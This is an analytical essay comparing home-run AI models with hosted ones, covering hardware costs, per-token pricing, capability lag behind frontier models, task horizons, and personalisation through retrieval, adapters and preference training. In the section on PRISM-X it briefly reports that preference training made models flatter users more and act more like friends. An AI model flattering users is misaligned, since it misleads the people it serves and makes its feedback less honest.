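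The cheapest 128 GB machine in Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) was GMKtec's AMD-based EVO-X2. The M5 Max successor to the critic's Mac starts at $3,099 with a 40-core graphics processor, according to Notebookcheck. Raising its memory to 128 GB adds $2,000, according to Daring Fireball's *Memory and Storage Configurations and Pricing for the New Mac Minis* (2026). The last column of the table gives the top speed of a dense 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits.

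| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMKtec EVO-X2 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | $3,500 | 19 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $6,995 | 20 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | $5,100 | 45 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $9,500 | 89 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | $22,299 | 89 |

The DGX Spark looks like poor value here, but it does arithmetic quickly, which helps with long documents. The largest Mac is expensive even for the amount of memory it has. *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026) reports that Apple charges $15,500 to raise the memory from 96 GB to 512 GB. Even 512 GB is too little for Ergo at 4 bits.

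Owners can get better results without buying anything, because developers keep improving the models that fit on a personal computer. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best models a top MacBook Pro could run. Their score on a combined index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the hardware had barely changed.

### Why data centres are cheaper

A data centre has faster chips than a personal computer. Nvidia's B200 reads 8,000 GB a second from memory, so it could generate almost 600 tokens a second for one user of the 27-billion-weight model. With batching, it could in principle serve 64 users at that speed, for a total of 38,000 tokens a second, but the arithmetic and each user's stored results keep the actual total lower.

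Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured how much electricity is saved by handling many questions at once. When a B200 handled 64 questions at a time instead of one, its power rose from 255 watts to 883, but the energy per question for Qwen3-8B fell from 6,449 joules to 548. Across three models, the chip gave between 11 and 20 times as many correct answers for the same energy.

Without batching, the B200 gave only 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as the Mac, although a more specialised chip from SambaNova gave 6.5 to 7.4 times as many. With batching, the B200's lead over the Mac was about 28-fold for Qwen3-8B and 31-fold for gpt-oss-120b. These figures cover only the AI chips, not cooling or the rest of the building.

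A home user can do a little batching by running several agents on the same model at once. But one household rarely has 64 tasks waiting, and its computer sits idle while everyone sleeps. A data centre can serve people in other time zones and spread the cost of its chips over many more hours.

### The price of a million tokens at home

The cost of running a model at home is the time it takes to write the tokens multiplied by the hourly cost of the machine:

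cost per million tokens = 10⁶ / (3600 × s) × (P / (365 × L × h) + w × e)

Here, s is the speed in tokens per second, P is the machine's purchase price, L is its lifetime in years, h is the number of hours a day it generates text, w is its power in kilowatts, and e is the price of a kilowatt-hour.

Suppose the critic pays $5,100 for the Mac with an M5 Max and keeps it for four years. It draws 200 watts, and electricity costs 18 cents a kilowatt-hour. Assume it generates 30 tokens a second with the dense 27-billion-weight model and 100 with gpt-oss-120b, both well below the theoretical limit. She is a light user who generates text for ten minutes a day. The mechanic is a heavy user whose agents generate text on an identical machine for twelve hours a day.

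| Cost per million tokens | Dense 27-billion-weight model | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Light user, 10 minutes a day | $194 | $58 |
| Heavy user, 12 hours a day | $3.03 | $0.91 |
| Electricity alone | $0.33 | $0.10 |
| Hosted, price of output | $0.45 | $0.60 |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues recorded these hosted prices in August 2025, and the price for the slightly smaller dense model is that of Qwen3-32B. If Digital Matters is right about the trend, hosted prices are probably no higher now, although DeepSeek raised its own in August.

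It makes no sense for the critic to buy the Mac just to save money. If she runs gpt-oss-120b for ten minutes a day, it generates about 1.8 million tokens a month. A host would charge about a dollar for those tokens, plus a fee for the text she sends. The Mac costs her $106 a month over its lifetime. Maple would give her access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model than her Mac can hold, for $20 a month.

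The mechanic comes much closer to breaking even. Hosts charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and agents read a lot. If her agents read twenty tokens for every one they write, at the recorded 15 cents per million, the hosted price rises from $0.60 to $3.60 for each million tokens written. Her own machine also takes time to read, which at 1,000 tokens a second would bring its cost to about $2.70. She would save money at home, but small changes in these assumptions could reverse the result. For example, many hosts charge less for text an agent has already sent.

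A cheaper machine can cost more per token. GMKtec's machine has less than half the Mac's memory bandwidth. If its speed falls in proportion, the mechanic would pay about $1.57 per million written tokens with gpt-oss-120b, instead of $0.91 on the Mac. The critic writes so little that she would still do better with the cheaper machine.

People who already own a suitable computer, however, pay only for the electricity, which costs less than a host would charge for either model. For someone who was going to buy a $2,500 Mac Studio anyway, the added cost is the extra $2,600 for the faster chip and more memory, minus the machine's resale value. Local models are therefore cheapest on hardware that people bought for another reason, which is usually a laptop with much less than 128 GB of memory.

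### How many questions a local model can answer

A cheap model is of little use if its answers are wrong. *Intelligence per Watt*, by researchers at Stanford and the hosting company Together AI, is the largest attempt to measure how often local models' answers would be good enough.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models, which they defined as models with up to 20 billion active parameters, on about a million questions. Half were real requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, and almost all the rest were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics. They added two smaller sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They ran the models on different chips, including the M4 Max, and recorded the time and energy each answer took.

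The best local model in 2023, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded on 23.2% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B reached 48.7% in 2024, and gpt-oss-120b reached 71.3% in 2025. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the best local model for each question, the figure rose to 88.7%.

They also calculated "intelligence per watt", the share of correct answers divided by the power the chip draws. It rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models accounted for a factor of 3.1 and better hardware for a factor of 1.7.

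The 88.7% figure has been repeated without its definition. The investor Tunguz rounds it to 89% in *intelligence per watt*, a post on his website, and says local models answer that share of everyday questions "as well as a frontier cloud model". There are several reasons to doubt this claim.

To begin with, Saad-Falcon and colleagues picked the best model for each question after seeing which ones had answered correctly. A person at home has to choose beforehand, or compare twenty answers without knowing which is right. Choosing with hindsight can make even bad models look good. If twenty models guessed at random on a question with ten possible answers, the chance that at least one of them would be right is

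1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

This effect, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't explain the whole result, because real models do much better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes. But it helps explain how the local models together beat the best of three leading closed models on three of the four sets of questions. For someone who runs one model, the relevant figure is 71.3%.

The chat questions also had an easy standard. A local model succeeded if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025. By this standard, gpt-oss-120b scored 89.2% and GPT-5 scored 81.9%. This is probably because most of the questions were too easy to separate the two, or because the judge preferred one model's style, rather than because gpt-oss-120b is the better assistant. Nearly half of the questions were about art, entertainment and other creative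 subjects.

Local models did worse on reasoning problems, which had reference answers. The best single model solved about 65%, and local models had barely improved on the hardest problems in two years. The study is inconsistent about how many of these problems at least one local model could solve. A chart gives 88.3%, but a table of results by subject gives 63.0% overall and only 41% for architecture and engineering. If 63.0% is right, the combined figure for chat and reasoning falls from 88.7% to about 81%.

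The main test used single questions with no follow-ups, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues removed very long requests and chat messages in languages other than English. The closed models also date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them. The study is good evidence that one local model can handle most short, ordinary requests, but it provides much less evidence about a month-long project with hundreds of documents.

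### Agents and phones

In an appendix, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report on 245 longer tasks in which an agent used tools or typed commands into a computer. They ran the same open-weight models on a Mac with an M4 Max chip and on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. MiniMax-M2.5, with its weights compressed to fit on the Mac, completed 37.5% of the command-line tasks there, compared with 39.7% on the server. It completed 14.2% of the general assistant tasks on the Mac and 16.4% on the server.

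Moving the model to a home computer, a Mac, reduced its accuracy only slightly but made it take about eleven times as long. The model wasn't very good at these tasks on either machine. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the test, which included no closed models, a sanity check.

This test also shows that intelligence per watt can be misleading, because it ignores how long a task takes. On the command-line tasks, the Mac scored 3.7 times as high as the server because it drew about a quarter of the power. But it took so much longer that it used nearly three times as much energy per task. Electricity companies charge for energy, so correct answers per joule is the better measure of cost. Power matters more when heat or a battery limits what a device can do.

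An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory and reads 60 GB a second. Qwen3-4B takes 2 GB at 4 bits, so the phone can write at most 30 tokens a second with it. In the study's tests, the phone took 37 seconds per question and got 38% right, while the Mac took 3.5 seconds and got 44.5% right. The phone used less than half as much energy as the Mac. The phone could be good enough for rewriting a short message on the train, but Qwen3-4B is much weaker than gpt-oss-120b.

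### Using both

A person can use both a local model and one hosted in a data centre. A program called a router can send easy questions to the local model and hard ones to the hosted model.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million questions. Four small models ran on M4 Max chips, and Qwen3-235B ran in a data centre on Nvidia H200 chips that handled 16 questions at a time. A perfect router would have sent about 81% of the questions to the small models, using 80.4% less energy and costing 73.8% less than sending everything to the large model. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time would have saved 64.3% of the energy and 59.0% of the cost.

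Most of these savings came from using smaller models, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues say, so a company could make similar savings by running the small models in its own data centre, where batching would make them cheaper still. They also calculated costs from hosted prices, so the figures don't include the price of a Mac. A household that bought one for this purpose would save much less, or lose money.

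The simulation also made imperfect routers look better than they would in practice, because every mistake sent the question to the large model, which still answered it well. A real router can give the local model a question that is too hard. If the mechanic gets a confident but wrong answer about a brake line, the router receives no signal to try again. She could have it send every doubtful question to the data centre, but then she would save less and more of her questions would leave the garage.

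Another method splits a single task between the two models. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon and Narayan, 2026) describes a system in which a hosted model breaks a task involving long documents into smaller pieces for a local model. The system kept 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at less than a fifth of the cost. If the critic wanted to compare all her reviews of one director, her computer could read them and the hosted model could combine the findings. The provider would see those findings but wouldn't need a copy of the whole archive.

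*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the large model with a small general model that divides a question among specialists in subjects such as law or biochemistry and then combines their answers. Training the specialists on structured material, such as formal proofs and maps of how facts relate, is supposed to teach them to reason more deeply. Memory wouldn't prevent this, since ten specialists with 8 billion weights each would take 40 GB at 4 bits, and only the ones needed for a question would have to run. But somebody would have to train a good specialist for every subject that people ask about, and the general model would have to pick the right ones for each question.

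## How far behind local models are, and when that matters

The critic's Mac can run gpt-oss-120b, and a hosting company can run Kimi K3.1 Pro for her. Both are open-weight models, but they trail the frontier by very different amounts. Capability lag is the time an open-weight or local model takes to match a closed model's score. Most estimates of it are for models like Kimi, which is far too large for her computer. The best model that fits on a personal machine is usually months further behind.

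### The best open-weight model of any size

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

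Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Ergo was 175. Someone who keeps a downloaded model for a year ends up a year further behind than on the day they downloaded it.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by about three and a half months on average. The estimate was rough: its 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3. Epoch AI's headline figure was three months. Epoch scored models on its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and measured how long open-weight models took to match each level of the best overall score. The gap had varied a lot. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model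 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, but it had changed its method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model hadn't been significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly resampled its benchmark results at random and recalculated the index. Epoch AI counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations.

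An open model can pass that test even if it is probably worse than the closed one. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, since the methods differ and the earlier confidence interval includes both figures.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, argues that open models are catching up faster than before. It divides the history of language models into eras and uses separate benchmarks for each, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right on the old ones. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began what the paper calls the agentic era. It concludes that the time open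 models need to catch up halves with each era.

The halving is less regular than that. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, the other leading closed model at the start of the agentic era. The method also measures how long open models take to catch the first leader of an era, which by then has successors. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

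In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) thought the gap was holding steady at about six months as of February, and he expected it to stay between six and nine months. He was surprised that it wasn't growing, given how much more the big American companies spend on research. Kimi's 93-day gap is shorter than he expected, but that figure comes from one good release on one index.

### The best model that fits at home

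In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models running on one top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The card's 32 GB of memory could hold a model with about 40 billion weights at 4 bits each, with room left for the software and a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models within the card's limit and another to the best models of any size, and measured the average time between them.

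The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's combined index, a little over seven months on two sets of exam-style questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. Developers can prepare a small model for a known exam more easily than they can make people like its answers, and Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer than its benchmarks suggested. However, small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

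The allowance of 8,000 tokens was also rather small, since a reasoning model can write 20,000 tokens for one answer. By Epoch AI's figures, storing the results for that many tokens would take about 15 GB and leave room for a model of only about 25 billion weights, although many newer models need less memory for this.

This estimate is now more than a year old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's research up to late October 2026, has no newer one for home hardware. Epoch's scores from May allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which fits on the same card, was released in February 2026 and scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3, so the small model was at least ten months behind. Both scores are uncertain by several points, and the two models might count as equal under the generous test.

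The critic's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on the same index, just below OpenAI's o3-mini at 141.6. It was therefore at least six months behind the frontier when OpenAI released it in August 2025. If she still uses it, she is using a model whose score the frontier passed nearly two years ago.

She can do better without buying a new computer. By May 2026, according to Hugging Face, Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 33 for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47, but fitting its 284 billion weights on a laptop meant compressing most of them to about 2 bits each. These scores are for the uncompressed models, and a 4-bit copy at home typically scores one to three points lower. A model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20, so Hugging Face reads too much into the index when it describes the two-year rise from 10 to 47 as intelligence doubling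 every 10.7 months.

Mozilla's September 2026 figures suggest that most of the gap comes from the size of the machine. On a newer version of the same index, the best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the closed leader, the best that fits on one server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on one GPU was 23 points behind. So about 20 of the 23 points come from using a small machine and only three from companies withholding their best weights, which means most of the gap at home would remain even if every developer published everything.

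Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk in favour of owning hardware, predicted that in roughly 18 months one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. That forecast implies a longer lag behind GPT-5.2, because GLM-5.2 itself took six months to pass it in Cloutier and colleagues' tests. If Osman is right, a gaming card will reach GPT-5.2's level as an agent about two years after GPT-5.2 did.

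### What the scores leave out

Some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on problems that resemble public benchmarks. This is harder with private benchmarks, because the testers keep the questions secret. In spring 2026, a comparison across 17 benchmarks found open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI also says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that its four-month estimate may therefore understate the gap.

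The private tests may exaggerate the difference, though. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosts that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to problems from FrontierMath, a supposedly private mathematics benchmark, and this may have made closed models look better than they were. The best open model is probably more than three or four months behind the best closed models, but less than eight to ten.

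Unreleased models also lengthen the lag. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of up to 114 days for Anthropic's Fable 5. Adding 114 days to Kimi's 93 would overstate the lag, at almost seven months, because developers of open models also need time between training and release. The extra months matter when judging how much power an AI company has, since it can use an unreleased model itself. They matter less to the critic deciding whether to cancel her subscription, because the provider isn't offering her that model.

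A larger problem is that a model's index score can be a poor guide to how well it works. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work and judged them by the standard the group expects of its employees. None met it, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

Both of those models are closed, so the result doesn't show that open ones are worse than they look. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in an earlier round were Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 65% on average. According to Mantell and Stewart, that round had only 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, so a few unusual tasks could have a large effect. Hong and colleagues give some reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at real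 work: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train for the test, and real work also requires a model to find the relevant information and use several tools.

Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say they still prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, even though K3 may score higher on their benchmarks. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, which an open-weight model doesn't come with.

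The lag also varies with the kind of work. K3 entered a ranking for building web pages in first place, Mozilla reports, and scored 88.3 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 88.8 on a test of command-line work. But DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% on finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. Most of these results come from the models' developers. In independent tests, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Lambert expects open models to stay closest in programming, because developers have plenty of public code to train on and can check automatically whether a program works.

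A person who mostly wants help with web pages may not notice that a local model is behind, while someone who needs to search a huge archive may find the same model useless. Lambert objects to averaging test scores because a good average can hide one terrible result.

### From months to hours of work

A lag in months is easier to interpret as a difference in the length of the tasks that models can finish. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If the frontier's horizon doubles at a steady rate, a model that lags behind it can handle tasks that are shorter by a factor of

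2^(lag / doubling time)

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the time horizons of closed models double every 5.5 months. Together, these figures imply that closed models have horizons 1.74 times as long as those of open models. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about seven hours.

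The table applies the same formula to other lags. It assumes that a lag on a general index carries over to task length, which is only roughly true.

| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Factor | Horizon if the frontier's is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026, from Raschka | 1.5 | 8.2 hours |
| 4.4 months | Open models, from Mozilla | 1.74 | 6.9 hours |
| 6 months | Open models under the stricter test, from Epoch AI | 2.1 | 5.6 hours |
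| 12 months | Upper estimate for a gaming card, from Epoch AI | 4.5 | 2.6 hours |
| 24 months | Implied by the forecast from Osman | 21 | 35 minutes |

At its horizon a model fails half the time, so a person who needs it to succeed nine times out of ten has to give it much shorter tasks. An open model will also sometimes finish a task well beyond its horizon. The boundaries are therefore much less sharp than in Mozilla's claim that either kind of model can do a task of under eight hours and neither can do one of over twelve.

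In February, a home model a year behind the frontier would have had a horizon of 2.6 hours, against 12 for the frontier. Newer closed models have longer horizons than Opus 4.6, and if the doubling continued at the same rate, the frontier would have reached about 42 hours by December and a home model a year behind about nine. The frontier's horizon would still be 4.5 times as long, and the gap would have grown from about 9 hours to 33, but the home model's owner could now hand over a full day's work.

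Open models might also close the gap. Mozilla found that their horizon was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But this is a long extrapolation from a simplified calculation, and developers who follow others' methods will probably slow down as they run out of methods to copy.

### Pass marks and rivals

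Whether a model 4.5 times worse is good enough depends on what its owner uses it for. Suppose the mechanic wants to translate a repair manual from German. Once her local model can do this accurately, a better model in a data centre gives her almost nothing extra. The task requires a fixed level of ability, so only the model's absolute ability matters, and the lag is how long she had to wait for a local model to reach that level.

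When she bids against other garages for used gearboxes, how her model compares with theirs matters more, so she may gain nothing from a better local model if theirs improve as much.

People who think local models are good enough mostly have in mind tasks that only need to be done to a certain standard, such as Raffel's taco recipe. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says that Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for "a thousand household uses", although it is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. Both are leading closed models, so this doesn't show that a home model would do as well. But the finding that gpt-oss-120b can already answer about 71% of single questions suggests that a home model would be good enough for many household uses. Lambert has also noticed that companies often set up an open model that performs well enough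 and never replace it.

The opposing view is that the most valuable tasks keep changing. Lambert himself still pays for the best closed models because they keep making new and more valuable kinds of work possible. By the time an open model can do that work, the best closed models can do something newer.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for some of this work, with 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, trading, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%, so the Chinese models tested did no better than that. The real gap may be larger, because safety filters blocked the two leaders from some tasks. Even so, Kan and colleagues say that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many ordinary tasks. They chose fields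 where extra intelligence is worth a lot, and many of these, such as trading, are competitive.

Even a moderate difference in quality can be costly when there are many rivals. On a test of professional work, Fable 5 was 92 points ahead of Kimi K3 on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, according to Mozilla. Under that system, the chance that a grader prefers the better model's work is

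1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 63%

K3 would still win 37% of the time against Fable 5, but the gap matters more when there are many competitors. Suppose the mechanic uses K3 to write a bid for a repair contract, and ten other garages use Fable 5. If the customer chooses in the same way as the graders, her chance of winning is 5.6%, compared with 9.1% if she used an equal model. She would lose more than a third of the contracts she would otherwise win. With a model small enough for her own computer, she would probably lose more.

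Often one job includes both kinds of task.

| Task with a pass mark | Related task with a rival |
|---|---|
| Explain a supplier's contract | Negotiate better terms with the supplier's agent |
| Find gearboxes that fit a car | Buy the cheapest one before another garage does |
| Fill in a simple tax return | Win a dispute against the tax authority's lawyers |
| Write a program to track her own stock | Sell the program against other companies' versions |
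| Check a film review for mistakes | Persuade an editor to print it instead of someone else's |
| Install security updates | Keep out an attacker who has a newer model |

The mechanic could use her local model for the tasks on the left and rent a stronger one for those on the right. That would keep much of her information on her own hardware, but she would still depend on a provider for the tasks with the most money at stake.

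For some tasks, the user isn't competing with anyone, but no level of accuracy is clearly good enough. If someone asks about chest pain, a model that is right 95% of the time is much better than one that is right 90% of the time. Relying on a local model that is a year behind could hurt them, and they might never find out that a better model would have given a different answer.

The pass mark for a task can also rise because other people have better models. A well-written letter used to help a job applicant stand out, but when every applicant can produce one, employers look for something else. A good local model would have given an applicant an advantage a few years ago, but now it only keeps her from falling behind.

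### Finding the boundary

Nobody can settle this dispute with general benchmarks, because they measure a model's ability and leave out what its rivals can do. An experiment could separate the two. A trade association might give some garages a strong hosted model and others a model that runs on a home computer, choosing at random. It would also vary the share of garages with the strong model from town to town, then compare their profits:

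profit = a × strength of own model − b × strength of rivals' models + everything else

If b is close to zero, garages need only a model that is good enough for the work. If b is about as large as a, only the difference between models matters, and the owner of a home model that lags by a constant factor will never catch up. Most work probably falls in between. The answer may also change as models improve, so the association would have to repeat the experiment.

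Records of how long people keep old models would also help show which tasks an older model is good enough for. Translation is probably one of them if translators keep using a two-year-old model when a better one is free and easy to install, but trading probably isn't if traders replace theirs within a week. Testers could also run private tasks on the compressed models people have at home, rather than the full-size versions in data centres, and have people grade the results against a fixed standard.

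The mechanic can do a small version of this herself. She could give last month's paperwork to her local model and to a hosted one, hide which model produced which result, and see whether she prefers either. If she can't tell them apart, the local model is good enough for her paperwork. She can't test her bids this way, because she would need to know what the other garages' models would offer.

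## What it takes to make a model personal

A home model a year behind the frontier could serve the mechanic better than a stronger one if it had access to what she knows. She has three main ways to provide that knowledge. She can have a program add her records to each question, train an adapter on those records, or train the model on her choices between pairs of answers.

### Adding records to the question

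When the mechanic asks about a rattle in an old Volvo, a program can search her thirty years of notes and add the most relevant ones to the model's prompt, ahead of her question. This method, called retrieval, doesn't change the model. Some programs rank notes by the words they share with the question. Others turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search for "rattle" can also find notes containing "knocking".

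Retrieval needs very little personal data. One useful note can be enough, and it can help within hours of being written. Retrieval matters most when the records are very long. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether models followed preferences that users had mentioned earlier. With 142,000 tokens of history, a simple reminder helped OpenAI's GPT-5 models about as much as retrieval did, but with 247,000 tokens retrieval worked best.

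The method works with any model, including the best hosted ones if the mechanic is willing to send the provider the notes that the program picks.

### Training an adapter

Fine-tuning instead puts information from the records into the weights, which a model stores in large tables of numbers called matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. An adapter leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

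W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The narrow dimension r, here 16, is the adapter's rank, and α sets how strongly the adapter affects the model. Training changes only B and A, which together hold

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

numbers, or 0.8% as many as W. The thin matrices can't express every possible change to W. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, cite research in which adapters took in less new material than full fine-tuning but also disturbed the model's existing abilities less.

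Adapters save a lot of memory because training stores three extra values for every number it changes. One is the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust the number, and the other two help set the size of the adjustment. The table applies this to a model with 8 billion weights and an adapter 0.8% as large, with 16 bits per value except where a column lists a different size.

| Held in memory | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | Adapter, model at 4 bits |
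|---|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Adapter's weights | none | 0.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Three extra values per trained number | 48 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Total | 64 GB | 16.5 GB | 4.5 GB |

Training also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) describes training a small adapter for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3-8B on an iPhone 17 Pro. Training used up to 5.6 GB of memory with texts of 256 tokens, and the phone shut the program down at 512 tokens. The critic's Mac has far more memory. Full fine-tuning of her 27-billion-weight model would need at least 216 GB, but an adapter would need only about 15 GB plus working memory.

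Training an adapter saves more memory than time, because each step still runs the text through the whole model and back. Geyko and colleagues put the saving in arithmetic at about a third. If the critic has a thousand 700-word reviews, they come to roughly a million tokens. At the speeds measured for a model with 3 billion weights, the phone would need about ten hours to go through them three times. That would use more than two full battery charges, and she would have to leave the screen on throughout.

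### Training on choices

The critic may find it easier to pick the better of two summaries than to explain what she likes about it. In preference training, she compares pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones she chose. A common version, direct preference optimisation, tries to reduce this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new/old chance of chosen answer) − log(new/old chance of rejected answer)])

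The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. Before training, each answer's new and old probabilities are equal, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

Personalising a model can take fairly few judgements from its user. *FaST* (2025) reports good results with fewer than 100 from one person, compared with about 1,000 for some other methods designed for small amounts of data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) adapts to a new person from 50 pairwise choices, but only after learning from other people's choices. Someone using this second method at home would need a public collection of such choices as well as her own.

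### What personal training adds

The best test of preference training on real users is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic Llama model with 8 billion weights
- the same model after training on the whole group's ratings
- a version that also learned from the individual's own ratings, which it stored as a short list of numbers placed before each prompt
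- a generic model with a written description of the user in its prompt, which for some people was a much larger Llama with 70 billion weights

People rated the group-trained model 4.3 points above the generic one on a 100-point scale, and the individually trained model 5.8 points above it. Training on the whole group's preferences therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain. People said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the individual version than for the generic model, but only 10 cents more than for the group version, and that 10-cent difference could be due to chance.

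The models with a written description did worst, 3.6 points below the generic one. Even the 70-billion-weight model with a description scored lower than the individually trained small one, so a small personal model can beat a larger general one. But much of the penalty arose because the descriptions led to shorter answers and people preferred longer ones. Kirk and colleagues also found that preference training made the models flatter users more and act more like friends, and users rewarded both. A model trained on the critic's choices might learn to praise her drafts, which would make it less useful to her as an editor.

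Adapters trained on a person's records can help much more, at least for people with many records. Geyko and colleagues tested how well a model could predict the tags that 100 users would give films. With an adapter trained on many people's records, it got 36.1% right, and adding a second adapter trained on the user's own history raised this to 48.8%. Most of that 12.7-point gain depended on using the user's own records, since a stranger's history added only 1.2 points.

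A few heavy users account for most of that improvement. With every user weighted equally, the average gain was only 3 points. Users with fewer than 100 records gained 0 to 4 points, while the eight with 100 or more gained 17. Personal adapters added less than one point in sorting news articles or writing headlines, and they slightly worsened results on two other writing tasks. Adapters trained on the phone did nearly as well as those trained on a server.

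*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compares adapters with retrieval and finds that they fail in different ways. The test questions covered facts in the histories of 50 invented people, as well as things the histories never mentioned. Adapters got more of the real facts right, 56% to 74% (the paper's figures differ) against 35% for retrieval. But when the history contained no answer, the adapters indicated this only 9% of the time and otherwise produced a made-up answer. Retrieval, with an instruction to indicate when nothing relevant was found, got 99% of these questions right. The same instruction raised the adapters only to 53%. The mechanic should therefore look up a customer's last oil change in her records instead of relying on an adapter for it.

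On real authors' stories, adapters captured style much better than retrieval. They made each token of an author's unseen writing about 1.6 times as probable on average, compared with 1.06 times for retrieval. This advantage disappeared when Deng repeated the test with a different base model, so it may depend heavily on the model and the training method.

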